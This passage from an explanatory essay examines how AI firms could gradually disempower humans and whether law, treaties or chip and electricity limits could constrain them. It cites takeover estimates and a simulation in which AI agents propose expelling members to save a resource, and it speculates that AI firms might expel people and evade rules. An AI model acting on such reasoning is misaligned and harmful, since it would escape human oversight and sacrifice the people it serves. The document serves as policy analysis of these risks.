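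Governments might step in, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government's loyalty to its citizens also depends on needing them. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Some oil states, funded by oil instead of taxes, answer less to their citizens, and a state funded by taxes on AI firms might do the same. If it used those taxes to support its citizens, they would depend on a state that no longer needed them.

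How likely this is remains a matter of judgement. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that people will gradually hand control to AI and die out through pollution, resource depletion, war or some combination. This is a personal estimate, not based on a model of the economy. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress will continue uninterrupted. Progress has not stalled so far, but even if it continues, people need not keep giving AIs more authority.

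### Could law police AI firms?

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose AI agents interact, warns that agents that respect a shared resource soon lose out to agents that don't. It therefore recommends rules that bind all agents. Research on human commons has shown that monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that rise with repeated offences can sustain a resource.

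Law has several advantages over policing among cells or insects. A government can tax everyone to pay for inspectors, which avoids the free-riding that weakens policing in Frank's model. A legislature can ban a practice before any firm has profited from it, whereas a bee can eat only the eggs that other workers have already laid. A court can order a firm to change a harmful policy in every copy at once. Inspectors can read an AI firm's instructions and accounts, although the firm may behave better when it knows they are watching. AI firms also need power stations and large data centers, which are hard to hide.

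The Montreal Protocol of 1987 ended nearly all production of the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, and every country joined. In 2018, air measurements revealed new emissions of one banned gas. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell. But few companies made those gases, and they had substitutes to sell. Treaties on carbon dioxide, which almost every business emits, have achieved much less. Advanced chips are more like the ozone-destroying gases, because only a handful of companies can make them. A treaty that limited chips or electricity for AI would require monitoring few factories, but countries would have to give up much more than they did under the Montreal Protocol.

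AI agents might also make rules for themselves. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let agents in a GovSim lake write laws as short programs and vote on them, and the simulation enforced the laws that passed. When the lake could feed everyone, the share of groups that lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving was 52.5% without laws and 75% with them, though the difference could be chance after accounting for the number of comparisons. When the lake shrank until it could no longer feed all five agents, the share was 0% without laws and 2.5% with them. The agents often proposed expelling a member to save the rest, but passed only 1.6% of the proposals whose preview named the victim.

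Two changes each raised survival in the shrunken lake to 27.5%. One gave each group a starting reserve of 100 units, and ten of the 11 successful groups kept all their members. The other let the agents reason at length before acting, and all 11 successful groups expelled someone. AI firms that governed themselves might also save a resource by expelling some of its users, and people would be obvious candidates if they used much of it and contributed little.

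Human governments would therefore have to set the limits. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AIs may own and taxing AI revenue to support people. They expect these measures to be stopgaps, because the more a rule reduces profits, the more firms gain by evading it, and countries with strict rules may fall behind others. They also write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for preventing gradual disempowerment.

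That is a good reason to doubt that law will hold indefinitely, but not a reason to think it would fail if governments acted now. People still own the firms, staff the courts and armies, and make the chips. A limit on total emissions or waste heat would protect people even from firms that had no use for them, as long as governments could cut off electricity to any firm that violated it. Once firms can build their own chips and power stations, governments will lose the easiest way to enforce such a limit.
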